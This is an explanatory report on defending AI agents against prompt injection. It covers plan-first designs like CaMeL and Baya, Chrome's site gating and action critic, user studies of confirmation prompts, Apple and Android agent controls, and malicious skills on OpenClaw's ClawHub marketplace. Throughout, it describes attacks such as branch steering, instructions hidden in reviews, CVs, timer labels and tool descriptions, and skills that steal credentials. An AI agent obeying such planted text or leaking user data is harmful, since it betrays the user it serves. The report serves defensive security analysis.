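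A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, which CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information from it indirectly. In one, the attacker learns private information from whether the program stops with an error.

### Agents that have to look at the screen

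An agent that operates a screen normally looks at it before every step. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for whatever might appear, including login pages, cookie notices and buttons in unexpected places.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a complete branching plan in advance. At each branch, a separate vision model looks at the screen, and software uses its answer to choose among the actions already in the plan. For example, the agent closes a cookie notice if one is visible and otherwise continues. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

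The design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of a strong agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the share was 28 percent. A user can't always run an errand five times and keep the best result, especially if the errand involves a payment.

Fixing the plan in advance also leaves the agent open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step, but can send the agent down the wrong branch by making the vision model output something false. In one test, the agent clicked an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice and went to the attacker's website. Cross-checks against the page's underlying structure caught only some versions of this attack, and a check by a second vision model also failed.

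Replacing the screen with structured operations removes much of this opportunity for attackers. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a web agent that writes its whole program before it opens the website. The program calls documented operations, such as searching for a product or adding it to the cart. If the program fails, the planner gets a restricted error report with no text from the site.

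| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with browser and structured operations | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Baya completed more tasks than the less secure agents, so making an agent more secure doesn't always make it less useful. But it took almost four times as long as the ordinary agent with structured operations, and the researchers had to build the list of operations for each website by hand. Chow and colleagues also exclude attacks that change a result without adding a step, as when a dishonest seller gets the agent to choose a counterfeit.

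Another design, in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), keeps the agent on the live page but has the planner judge one element at a time, without the text of the others. This prevents hostile text in one element from affecting decisions about another, but it also prevents the planner from comparing values across elements, such as the prices of two flights.

### Google's browser agent

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a page on one site can't read the user's data on another. An agent that works on several sites can carry data across that barrier. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports a successful data theft of this kind against ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also had the conditions that would allow the same attack if an injection succeeded.

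Google's published design for Chrome is meant to restore the barrier. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that determines which sites are relevant to each task. The agent has read-only access to some of these sites and can also click and type on others. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent could read the recipe site and fill a cart at the grocer's site, but it couldn't open the user's webmail. Chrome can also keep the model from seeing embedded content that comes from unrelated sites, such as advertisements.

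The gating function receives no untrusted web content. A model helps decide which new sites are relevant, but Chrome's software enforces the gating function's decisions. Google's initial release used a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. A fixed check also restricts model-written addresses to known, public ones.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the main model proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it, and the main model has to try something else or hand control back to the user.

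These measures are best at stopping an agent that is no longer doing its task. They are probably less effective against a hostile review on the shop's own page, because the shop is a permitted site and the user asked the agent to add a shirt to the cart. The critic may be unable to detect that the review led the agent to the wrong shirt.

Chrome also asks the user to confirm some actions. It asks before the agent visits sensitive sites, such as banks, which it recognises from a fixed list. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, presumably because software can't always tell when a click will do either.

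### What a confirmation has to show

Most of these designs ask the user when software can't settle a question. Whether that helps depends on what the user sees. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a bare "Allow this action?" doesn't tell people enough to decide.

Even an accurate description of the next action may not be enough for the user to catch an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

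Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six safe and six unsafe requests. The most detailed prompt repeated the user's original restriction, described the exact action and explained its consequence, for example that the attachment contained data from the full invoices. These facts came from a log kept by trusted software, because a misled agent's account might be false.

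| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

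People clearly made fewer mistakes when the prompt gave more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence may also help, but the study was small and the difference could be chance. People took twice as long to answer the best prompt as the simplest one, and they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might approve more in real use, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and a person who has seen hundreds of harmless ones has less reason to look closely.

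### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best measurements of this effect. Users of the company's coding agent approved 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

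Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that check, and the testers weren't risking their own files. But the gap is so large that more careful users probably wouldn't close it.

Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. Asking users to approve the plan for a whole task may therefore be a better safeguard than asking them to approve 20 separate steps.

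When approval prompts are frequent, many people switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and some reports involved both problems.

Rules that people set in advance seem like a good alternative. Yan tested them with 113 people who did not work in software, using a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. No attacker was involved, so the study measures how well people supervise an agent, not how well they detect injections.

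People who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones, compared with about 40 percent for people who set rules. The rule-setters could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. In a third group, a model approved routine actions and referred all seven excessive ones to the user, but participants still approved 46 percent of those. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since many people would welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, an accurate detector does limited good if an inattentive person makes the final decision.

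People are even less likely to notice a misled agent when they aren't prompted to check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks with a compromised agent. In one task, a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed the attack, and 2.7 percent correctly identified it. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the work and were easy to verify.

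### Whether the limits make agents useless

People want agents to read strangers' messages, use private information and act without supervision. If security means giving up one of these, users may reasonably prefer a less secure agent or do the task themselves.

The results depend heavily on which errands are tested. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis showing that no task in WebArena, the benchmark behind Baya's good results, required the agent to take new instructions from a web page. At the opposite extreme, all 60 tasks in the *AgentDyn* (2026) benchmark require the agent to change its plan along the way and include helpful instructions from third parties. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. Agents using some filters did even worse, because the filters blocked the helpful instructions along with the hostile ones. Real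 errands are probably a mixture of both kinds, but neither benchmark measures the proportions.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that, for errands an agent can plan in advance, the usual comparison exaggerates how much strict controls reduce the number of tasks completed. It counts every task the unprotected agent completes, as though no one had to approve its actions. In practice, a cautious developer makes such an agent ask before each consequential step. With OpenAI's o3-mini model and no approvals allowed, an ordinary agent completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 59.1 percent for their own design, Prudentia. When approvals were allowed, FIDES needed fewer than half as many as the ordinary agent. Strict rules can thus save the user's attention for the few actions that need it. However, the comparison assumes that people would refuse any harmful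 action shown to them, which the studies of confirmation contradict.

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text, such as doing whatever a school's letter requires. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* calls these tasks the deepest open problem for defences of this kind. Prudentia handles them by letting the user endorse a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email and the agent does all ten, instead of asking about each one. However, the user has to read the whole email carefully, and the displayed email may not include all the text that the model will read.

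## Controls that the owner of an operating system can enforce

An agent's developer can build most of the limits described so far. The company that controls the operating system can add others, because agents reach apps through its software.

An app's developer sees only a small part of what an agent is doing. When an agent sends a photo app a request to delete an album, the app doesn't receive the reason. The app can prompt the user to confirm, but it has no way to check whether the agent has just read a stranger's email. A platform owner that supplies both the agent and the operating system can take the email into account. It can also check whether the phone is locked and which app drew each window, set minimum rules for every developer, including careless ones, and restrict which apps people install.

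### One request through Siri AI

Apple's talk on securing apps uses an imaginary social network for tea drinkers, called Loose Leaf, whose developers want people to be able to delete photos by asking Siri. The action passes through five steps:

1. While writing the app, the developers turn the delete function into an App Intent and adopt a schema, which is Apple's template for a common kind of action.
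2. The schema gives the action a default rule on whether the user must unlock the phone first. It also adds risk metadata, Apple's internal record of the action's side effects, which in this case marks the action as destructive.
3. When a user asks for something, Siri's model chooses an action and fills in the details, such as which photos to delete.
4. Before running the action, the system passes the risk metadata to a risk-evaluation component, which combines it with the current state of the system.
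5. If the component rates the risk as high, the system asks the user to confirm. If the user declines, the app never receives the instruction to delete anything.

If the user asks only for a summary of a message, but text hidden in the message leads the model to choose the delete action, the same check still applies. The user sees a request to delete photos, which has nothing to do with the summary and is easy to refuse.

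Data poisoning is harder to catch by asking the user for confirmation. For example, when a user asks to delete blurry photos and hidden text changes which photos the model selects, a confirmation helps only if it shows the selected photos and the user looks at them.

The unlock rule mainly protects against a different attacker, someone holding the phone. Siri works from the lock screen, so without such a rule a thief could ask it to read or delete things. Developers can make a schema's rule stricter but not weaker. If they try to weaken it, the app won't build, and Apple's tools report the minimum policy allowed. But developers who write an action without a schema have to set the rule themselves, and the mobile security company NowSecure warns that a configuration mistake could expose sensitive functions.

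### A timer that carries instructions

Actions that look harmless can still need a check. Apple gives the example of setting a timer for brewing tea, where the danger is that the model can write the timer's text label.

If a user asks Siri to set a timer from a recipe posted by a stranger, hidden text in the recipe could put an instruction in the timer's label. That instruction would reach the model again when the user later asked which timers were running.

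Apple lets the decision to ask for confirmation depend on context, so the system can set most timers without asking. If it always asked, users would have to confirm even routine timers, and if it never asked, attackers could keep using a timer's label. Apple doesn't specify which contexts count as risky, but an obvious candidate is when the model has just read something from outside.

The check probably works best at the time the model writes the label. When the user later lists the timers, the label looks like the user's own data unless the system has recorded where the text came from. CaMeL's interpreter records this for every piece of data, but Apple hasn't said whether Siri does.

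### Which parts are fixed rules

Apple advises developers to use deterministic controls as a baseline because their guarantees are "easier to audit and reason about". Siri AI has several such controls. The system evaluates an action's risk before running it, a refusal always stops the action, and an action that requires an unlocked phone won't run on a locked one.

The decision whether to ask the user is harder to classify. Apple says the system is more likely to ask about actions with risky side effects, but it hasn't published the factors or their weights, so outside researchers can't predict which attacks will trigger a question. But asking only in risky contexts should reduce the number of prompts, and Anthropic's tests of its coding agent showed that people quickly stop paying attention to frequent prompts.

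Apple's talk also describes two ways to change what the model reads. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, but Apple classes it as probabilistic because an attacker can word an injection to cancel the marks. Redaction removes personal details before the text reaches the model. It gives stronger protection, since a model can't leak a passport number it never received, but the software must first recognise the number as sensitive. Apple used some of the measures from the talk in Siri AI but didn't say which.

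Developers who build their own agents with Apple's tools can add a similar check. It runs whenever the model requests a tool, and if the check fails, the tool doesn't run. Loose Leaf's developers could use this to require confirmation for every tea order, but they would have to write that rule themselves, whereas Siri's schemas come with one.

None of this prevents hostile text from misleading the model. Apple calls solving indirect prompt injection "an active research area" and tells developers to assess how exposed their app is and reduce the risk. In *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session at the same conference, Apple said its approach is to restrict what the model may do and to treat untrusted content as data, not instructions. Software can enforce the restrictions, but it cannot guarantee that current language models will treat content only as data. According to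 9to5Mac, researchers have bypassed the safeguards on Apple's on-device model once, and Apple has since hardened them.

### Declared functions on Android

Android's AppFunctions serve the same purpose as App Intents. In Google's example, a user asks an assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and calls a function in the shopping-list app to add them.

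AOSP Books' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an independent guide to Android's source code, describes what the operating system checks before each call. Android confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be and has the necessary permission. The caller must also be on a list of approved agents, which Google can update remotely. Android then checks whether this agent may use this particular app. The phone's software can grant that access in advance, but the user's choice takes priority. Finally, the function must be switched on, which the app's developer controls.

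These checks are deterministic, and they keep unknown apps from posing as assistants. They don't establish why the assistant is making the call. If someone posing as Lisa hides instructions in the recipe and the assistant follows them, Android lets it continue because it is still an approved agent with the right permission. Tymshare's compiler had the same problem. The checks do limit the damage, because the assistant can call only functions that developers have declared, in apps it can access.

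An agent relies on developers' descriptions of their functions to choose the right one, so a dishonest developer could also put hostile instructions for the agent in a description. For now the risk is small, because Google admits only selected apps to the whole pipeline. In May 2026, it was still testing the connection to Gemini privately.

Android's source code also includes a feature that logs these calls. According to utzcoz (2026), a developer who has analysed that code, each entry records which agent called which app, when, and whether the call came from a user's question or a scheduled task. The system keeps entries for seven days. The log could help someone reconstruct what an agent did after reading hostile text, but a timer label or calendar entry can last much longer than a week.

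Bayton, a site about managing Android devices at work, reports that an employer's administrators can switch off AppFunctions entirely and that the functions don't return data from apps in a separate work profile. However, fully managed devices allow automation unless an administrator restricts it.

### Computer Control

Many apps declare no functions, so Google has built a second system, described in Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, for operating them through their screens. A preinstalled assistant asks for a session with up to six apps, and Android shows the user a permission dialog. If the user agrees, Android opens the apps on a virtual display, a separate screen that exists only in software. The assistant takes screenshots of this display, taps and types on it, and can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a payment. Meanwhile, the user can do something else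 on the phone's real screen.

The research frameworks in Zhang and colleagues' tests had to borrow debugging and accessibility channels for this work. Computer Control gives preinstalled assistants a dedicated channel, and utzcoz's reading of the code shows several protections that borrowed channels lack:

- The agent can never open Android's permission screens, so it can't grant new powers to itself or to another app.
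- In the stricter of two modes, only the apps named at the start can run on the virtual display.
- The permission dialog is designed to resist tapjacking, in which another app covers a button to trick the user into tapping it.
- A session can't start while the phone is locked, and it ends if the agent's own process stops.

The strict mode should make the attack in *Mind the Gap* much harder. In that attack, a malicious app brought another app to the front just before the agent tapped. If the display allows only the named apps, the malicious app has no obvious way to do this unless it is one of them.

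Requiring the user to approve each app doesn't block a hostile product review that appears inside an approved app. The harm the review can do depends largely on which other apps are open in the session. An agent that has only a grocery app open can buy the wrong rice, but it can't forward the user's mail. With six apps open, including mail and messages, a session can easily contain the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

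The risk of a tap is also harder to rate than the risk of a declared action. Apple's schema for deleting photos marks the action as destructive wherever it appears. A tap carries no such information, so software has to work out from the screen that a particular button completes a purchase. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation" before it buys anything, but doesn't explain how Gemini recognises a purchase. If recognising a purchase depends on the model that reads the screen, an attacker who misleads the model may also be able to avoid the confirmation.

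Google's other measures mostly help users see and control what Gemini is doing. Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, and only in apps that the user has allowed. Besides the live view, a notification stays on the screen while Gemini works, and the user can't dismiss it. Google also promised to show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. Android Authority reported that a beta version of Android 17 added a settings page for agents that can read information or act in apps.

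These displays are more useful when an agent opens an app unrelated to its task than when it orders from the wrong seller in the right app. In its description of these measures, Google wrote that it was building new prompt injection safeguards into Android, similar to those in Chrome.

### Keeping hostile apps away from the agent

Most of the attacks through the screen required a malicious app on the victim's phone. A platform owner can make such an app harder to install and limit what it can do once installed.

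| Control | Attack it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| App review | A malicious or counterfeit app reaches the phone through the official store | Apps that do harm only when an agent is running |
| Developer verification | A banned developer returns under a new name | Harmful apps from developers who passed the check |
| Limits on drawing over other apps | Planted text, fake pop-ups and diverted taps | Hostile text inside the app the agent is using |
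| Limits on accessibility access | Fake login pages and theft of typed text | Apps to which the user grants access anyway |
| Delayed access to login codes | Theft of codes that arrive by text message | A misled assistant, which is exempt from the delay |

Apple and Google review apps before offering them in their stores. This review should catch many crude counterfeits, like the fake navigation app that received users' routes in Wu and colleagues' tests. It is less likely to catch the app in *Mind the Gap*, which malware scanners missed. A reviewer who tried that app without an agent running would probably notice little except that it switches screens at odd moments.

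Developer verification also applies to apps from outside the store. Google announced in August 2025 that certified Android devices would accept apps only from developers who had confirmed their identity. The requirement was due to begin in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and to spread to other countries later. As part of this process, Google checks who the developer is but doesn't inspect the app's contents. This should mainly make it harder for an attacker to start again after Google removes a malicious app.

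Android and iOS differ most in what an installed app may do to the screen. Unlike iOS, Android lets an app draw over other apps with the user's permission, because people use this for things like floating chat windows.

Android also lets apps from many developers provide accessibility services, which disabled people depend on, so Google can't simply remove the interface. Since Android 13, users have had to complete an extra step in settings before they can give this access to an app from outside a store. Google has announced monitoring for Android 17 that checks running apps for signs of abuse, such as misusing accessibility access or hiding their own icons, according to VPN Central's *Google Adds New AI-Powered Android Protections Against Scams, Malware, and Theft*.

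Android's rule on login codes protects against malicious apps but can fail to protect against a misled agent. Many services text customers a one-time code to log in, and malicious apps steal these codes to get into accounts. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17* explains that most apps must now wait three hours before reading such a message, by which time the code has usually expired. Digital assistants are exempt. The exemption is useful when an assistant is helping its user log in, but an attacker who misleads the assistant may get a fresh code that a malicious app couldn't read.

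All the controls in the table concern software on the phone. App review and developer verification have no effect on attacks sent by email or calendar invitation, because the attacker doesn't need to install anything.

### What private computing protects

Siri does as much as it can on the device and sends harder work to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 and originally ran on its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks. These include agents' use of tools, so the cloud system is part of how Siri AI acts in apps.

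Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists five requirements, which Apple says the move did not change:

- **Stateless computation:** the server uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical measures, and not just company policy, enforce the protections.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff have no special way in, even to repair a fault.
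- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one user's data without attacking the whole system.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Scientific American cautions that users largely have to take Apple's word for how the new system handles their data until Apple opens its arrangement with Google to the outside inspection it invites for the original system. The guarantees also cover only Apple's own service, so if an app sends data to another company's model, that company's policies apply.

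Even if Private Cloud Compute works perfectly, it protects data only while the model is processing it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins, makes this argument on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, using the example of an agent that plans a business dinner for six people.

The agent searches the user's messages for dates and food preferences. It learns that a guest called Mike is allergic to Sichuan pepper, and it may also come across a private conversation about Mike having an affair. Private computing can keep both facts from the company that runs the servers. But to find a restaurant, the agent has to send a query to a search engine or another AI model. A badly designed agent might send everything it knows about the guests, because that is the easiest way to get a good answer. Private information would then leave the phone even if the encryption worked as intended.

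Green argues that privacy then depends on the agent's judgement. The search engine's operator could profit from detailed queries, especially if it also designs the agent. A stranger could use prompt injection to make the agent send out far more than the dinner requires. A government could demand that the agent report suspected crimes. Private computing was built to guard against the provider that runs the model, which Green calls "a very small piece of any agentic system".

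A reader replied, without giving sources, that Siri AI's agents have no direct access to the public internet and get general knowledge from an index that Apple maintains. If this is right, it removes only some of the routes in Green's example. An agent that can send a message or a calendar invitation can still send private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

Green's distinction is sound, but technology can still help. Cryptography can't determine whether Mike's allergy belongs in a restaurant query, but other software can restrict what data is sent. Siri's confirmations do this, and CaMeL's rules on who may receive each piece of data do it more strictly. These measures are much more useful against strangers than against the platform owner, which writes the rules and can change them.

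### Apps that refuse agents

A platform owner can give an agent access to every app, but the companies that make the apps may object. Some did in December 2025, when ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on ZTE's Nubia M153. The assistant operates apps by simulating taps.

Within days, some users reported that WeChat had logged them out or stopped them from logging in. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security checks. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment service Alipay, and several banking apps also obstructed the assistant. On December 5, ByteDance announced that it would restrict the assistant's use in financial apps and some games, and for collecting rewards that apps offer to active users.

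The phone's maker and users had approved the assistant, but this wasn't enough because app makers objected. They had reasonable security grounds, since fraudsters also use software that simulates taps, and an app may be unable to tell it from the assistant. They also had commercial grounds, since an agent that goes straight to the checkout doesn't look at ads or recommendations. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

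Apps that block agents have a reliable but crude defence against injection. An agent that can't operate a banking app can't move money through it, even if it has read injected instructions to do so. But the user can't delegate a legitimate payment either, and the defence protects only apps whose makers choose to block agents.

Structured app actions let an app maker be more selective. It might declare an action for checking a balance but not one for making a transfer, so that agents can use only the former. Commercial pressure may lead it to declare more, because companies that stay out of Siri's workflows risk losing contact with customers, as NowSecure points out.

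App makers have less say over which agents may use the actions they declare. The engineer Adesina writes in a note in Android's code, *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission*, that apps can opt to disallow agents that hold the AppFunctions permission. But from the Android release code-named Cinnamon Bun, the system no longer identifies the calling agent to an app, according to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*. An app can apparently refuse agents as a group, but its function can't accept Gemini and refuse a rival. The user and Google make that choice, though the European Union has since restricted Google's power over it, as the European Commission explains in *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

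Computer Control gives app makers even less say. According to Google's guide, they don't need to change anything, and the assistant works out how to navigate their app once the user has granted permission. An assistant's developer may choose to exclude some apps, as Google did at first. McCullough (2026) wrote in *The Intelligent OS* that the early preview of Gemini's screen automation would work only with selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps.

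## Open agent platforms and their add-on marketplaces

Most of Apple's and Google's controls apply to agents that reach apps through the companies' own interfaces. People can also install an agent on a computer themselves, choose its AI model and give it whatever access they like. The main example, OpenClaw, is open-source software, so anyone can read, change and share its code.

OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026). It gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. The project has since become a nonprofit foundation with a full-time team.

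### How an OpenClaw agent works

The Gateway is the central program in an installation and runs continuously on the user's computer or on a server. According to freeCodeCamp, it routes messages, checks who is connecting and manages conversations. The user writes to the agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. The agent then works in the usual loop of actions and results.

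Rudolph (2026), writing for the project in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, describes two everyday uses of the agent. In one, the agent watches a parent's inbox for school emails and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In the other, the user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and sends the brother the answer. The second use has all three elements of the lethal trifecta: private mail, a message from someone else and an outgoing reply.

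OpenClaw can also read and write files, shop, take screenshots, control desktop applications and remember conversations from months ago. It can run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do nearly anything the user's account can do on the computer.

According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most messaging channels by default answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't pass the message to the agent. This keeps strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they can still put instructions in an email that the agent reads while watching the inbox. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* therefore advises users to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated".

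### Skills and tool servers

Users extend the agent with add-ons called skills. A skill is a package built around a text file of plain-language instructions for a task, such as summarising videos, and it may include scripts. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent loads the full text when the skill's description seems useful for the current task.

Training models to resist prompt injection offers limited protection against malicious skills. Developers train models to ignore instructions in a stranger's email, but an agent is meant to follow the instructions in a skill, because the user installed it for that purpose. The security company Snyk (2026) says a skill also inherits all the agent's permissions, including access to files and stored passwords and the ability to send messages.

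Most skills come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, which had about 67,000 skills at the end of May 2026. Users can install one by asking the agent in plain language, as *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes.

Add-ons can also connect the agent to a tool server, a program that offers actions through the Model Context Protocol and often runs on another company's computers. For example, ClawHub's *RADAAR* describes an add-on for managing social media accounts. The add-on forwards calls to 94 tools on the company's server, including tools that list inbox conversations, send replies and schedule posts. Even if the company is honest, such a service can expose the agent to strangers' messages and give it a way to answer them.

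The server also supplies a written description of each tool, and the model may treat it as an instruction. Koc and colleagues cite research on servers that change these descriptions after users connect. A check at installation would miss such a change.

### Malicious skills

Criminals began using ClawHub almost immediately. In early 2026, publishing a skill there required only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old.

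Koi (2026), another security company, examined all 2,857 skills on the marketplace with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and its researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. The audit, made public on February 1, found 341 malicious skills. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it called ClawHavoc. These skills looked professional but included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers chose subjects people were likely to search for, including cryptocurrency (111 skills) and YouTube (57). Another 29 skills had names similar to ClawHub.

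By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell from 11.9 percent to less than 8 percent as the marketplace grew.

A few people can be responsible for many of the malicious skills in a marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security team Antiy CERT traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The paper also describes how the attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones. ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities, which made it easy to open another account.

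### Flawed skills

Snyk's audit covered 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh, as of February 5. Its scanner combined fixed rules with several AI models, and people reviewed hundreds of the skills. The scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4 percent) and a problem of some kind in 1,467 (36.8 percent). The reviewers confirmed that 76 skills were malicious, and eight were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published its report.

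The 13.4 percent is the share of skills with critical problems, which range from malware to exposed secrets. A careless author can expose a secret by leaving a password in a published file, so the figure is not a share of malicious skills. Snyk's headline nevertheless uses "malicious payloads" for all 1,467 flawed skills. It also gives 36 percent as the share with prompt injection, while the table in the report gives 2.6 percent for ClawHub.

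The most common problem was third-party content, such as web pages or social media posts, which 17.7 percent of skills on ClawHub fetched. Such a skill can work as its author intended and still deliver a stranger's instructions to the agent. Snyk found secrets such as access keys in 10.9 percent of skills. Another 2.9 percent loaded material from an outside address while running, which lets whoever controls the address change the skill's behaviour after a reviewer has approved it.

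Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and the chipmaker NVIDIA, studied a much larger set, the 67,453 skills on ClawHub on May 31. An AI model had classified each one using the results of three scanners and information about the publisher. It rated 61.9 percent clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent malicious.

"Suspicious" here means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, which controls Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill was genuine, but it could receive commands in ways that were poorly disclosed. Users will probably come to ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of the marketplace's skills.

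The scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, only 468 were flagged by all three, and 81.9 percent were flagged by just one. The malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills but missed most of the suspicious ones. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the malicious ones.

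Other counts are smaller or less precise. *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. VirusTotal analyzed more than 3,016 skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics, according to *SoK* (2026).

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 1 | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | A researcher checked every finding |
| Snyk, February 5 | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | People confirmed them after a scan |
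| Koi, February 16 | More than 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) | Continued scanning |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | Rated "likely malicious" |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | Automated verdict |

These percentages don't form a trend. Snyk's 76 includes only skills its reviewers confirmed, and by then ClawHub may already have removed some of the skills Koi had reported. ClawHub had begun blocking malicious skills before the May figure, which Koc and colleagues decline to treat as an estimate of how common such skills are. Koi and Snyk also sell products that address the problem, so they benefit from alarming numbers. The table counts skills, not the people who installed them.

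### What an installation leaves open

OpenClaw users can also be at risk without installing any skills. The Gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Some users open it to a network to reach it from elsewhere, and anyone who can then connect without a password may be able to control the agent. Container images, ready-made packages for running the software on servers, accept outside connections by default, and OpenClaw tells users to add authentication. *OpenClaw vs NemoClaw vs NanoClaw*, a 2026 blog post, reports 135,000 exposed installations. That figure is best treated as unconfirmed, and an installation reachable from the internet may still require a password.

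Agents also attract thieves because they store keys to the services they use. Koi found a supposed weather skill that read the agent's stored keys and sent them to an outside address. OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 30, added a local store for secrets but does not encrypt them on the disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Encryption would help if someone copied the disk, but it would help less against a malicious skill, because the skill acts with the agent's own authority.

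By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands without asking for approval, which its documentation calls a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. The project later added an optional mode that applies fixed rules first, reviews low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and keeps a person involved. Frequent approval prompts would be a weak safeguard, as Anthropic's tests of its coding agent showed. A sandbox would not depend on the user's attention, and ClawBeat reports that OpenClaw 2.0 includes a new one for untrusted code, switched off by default.

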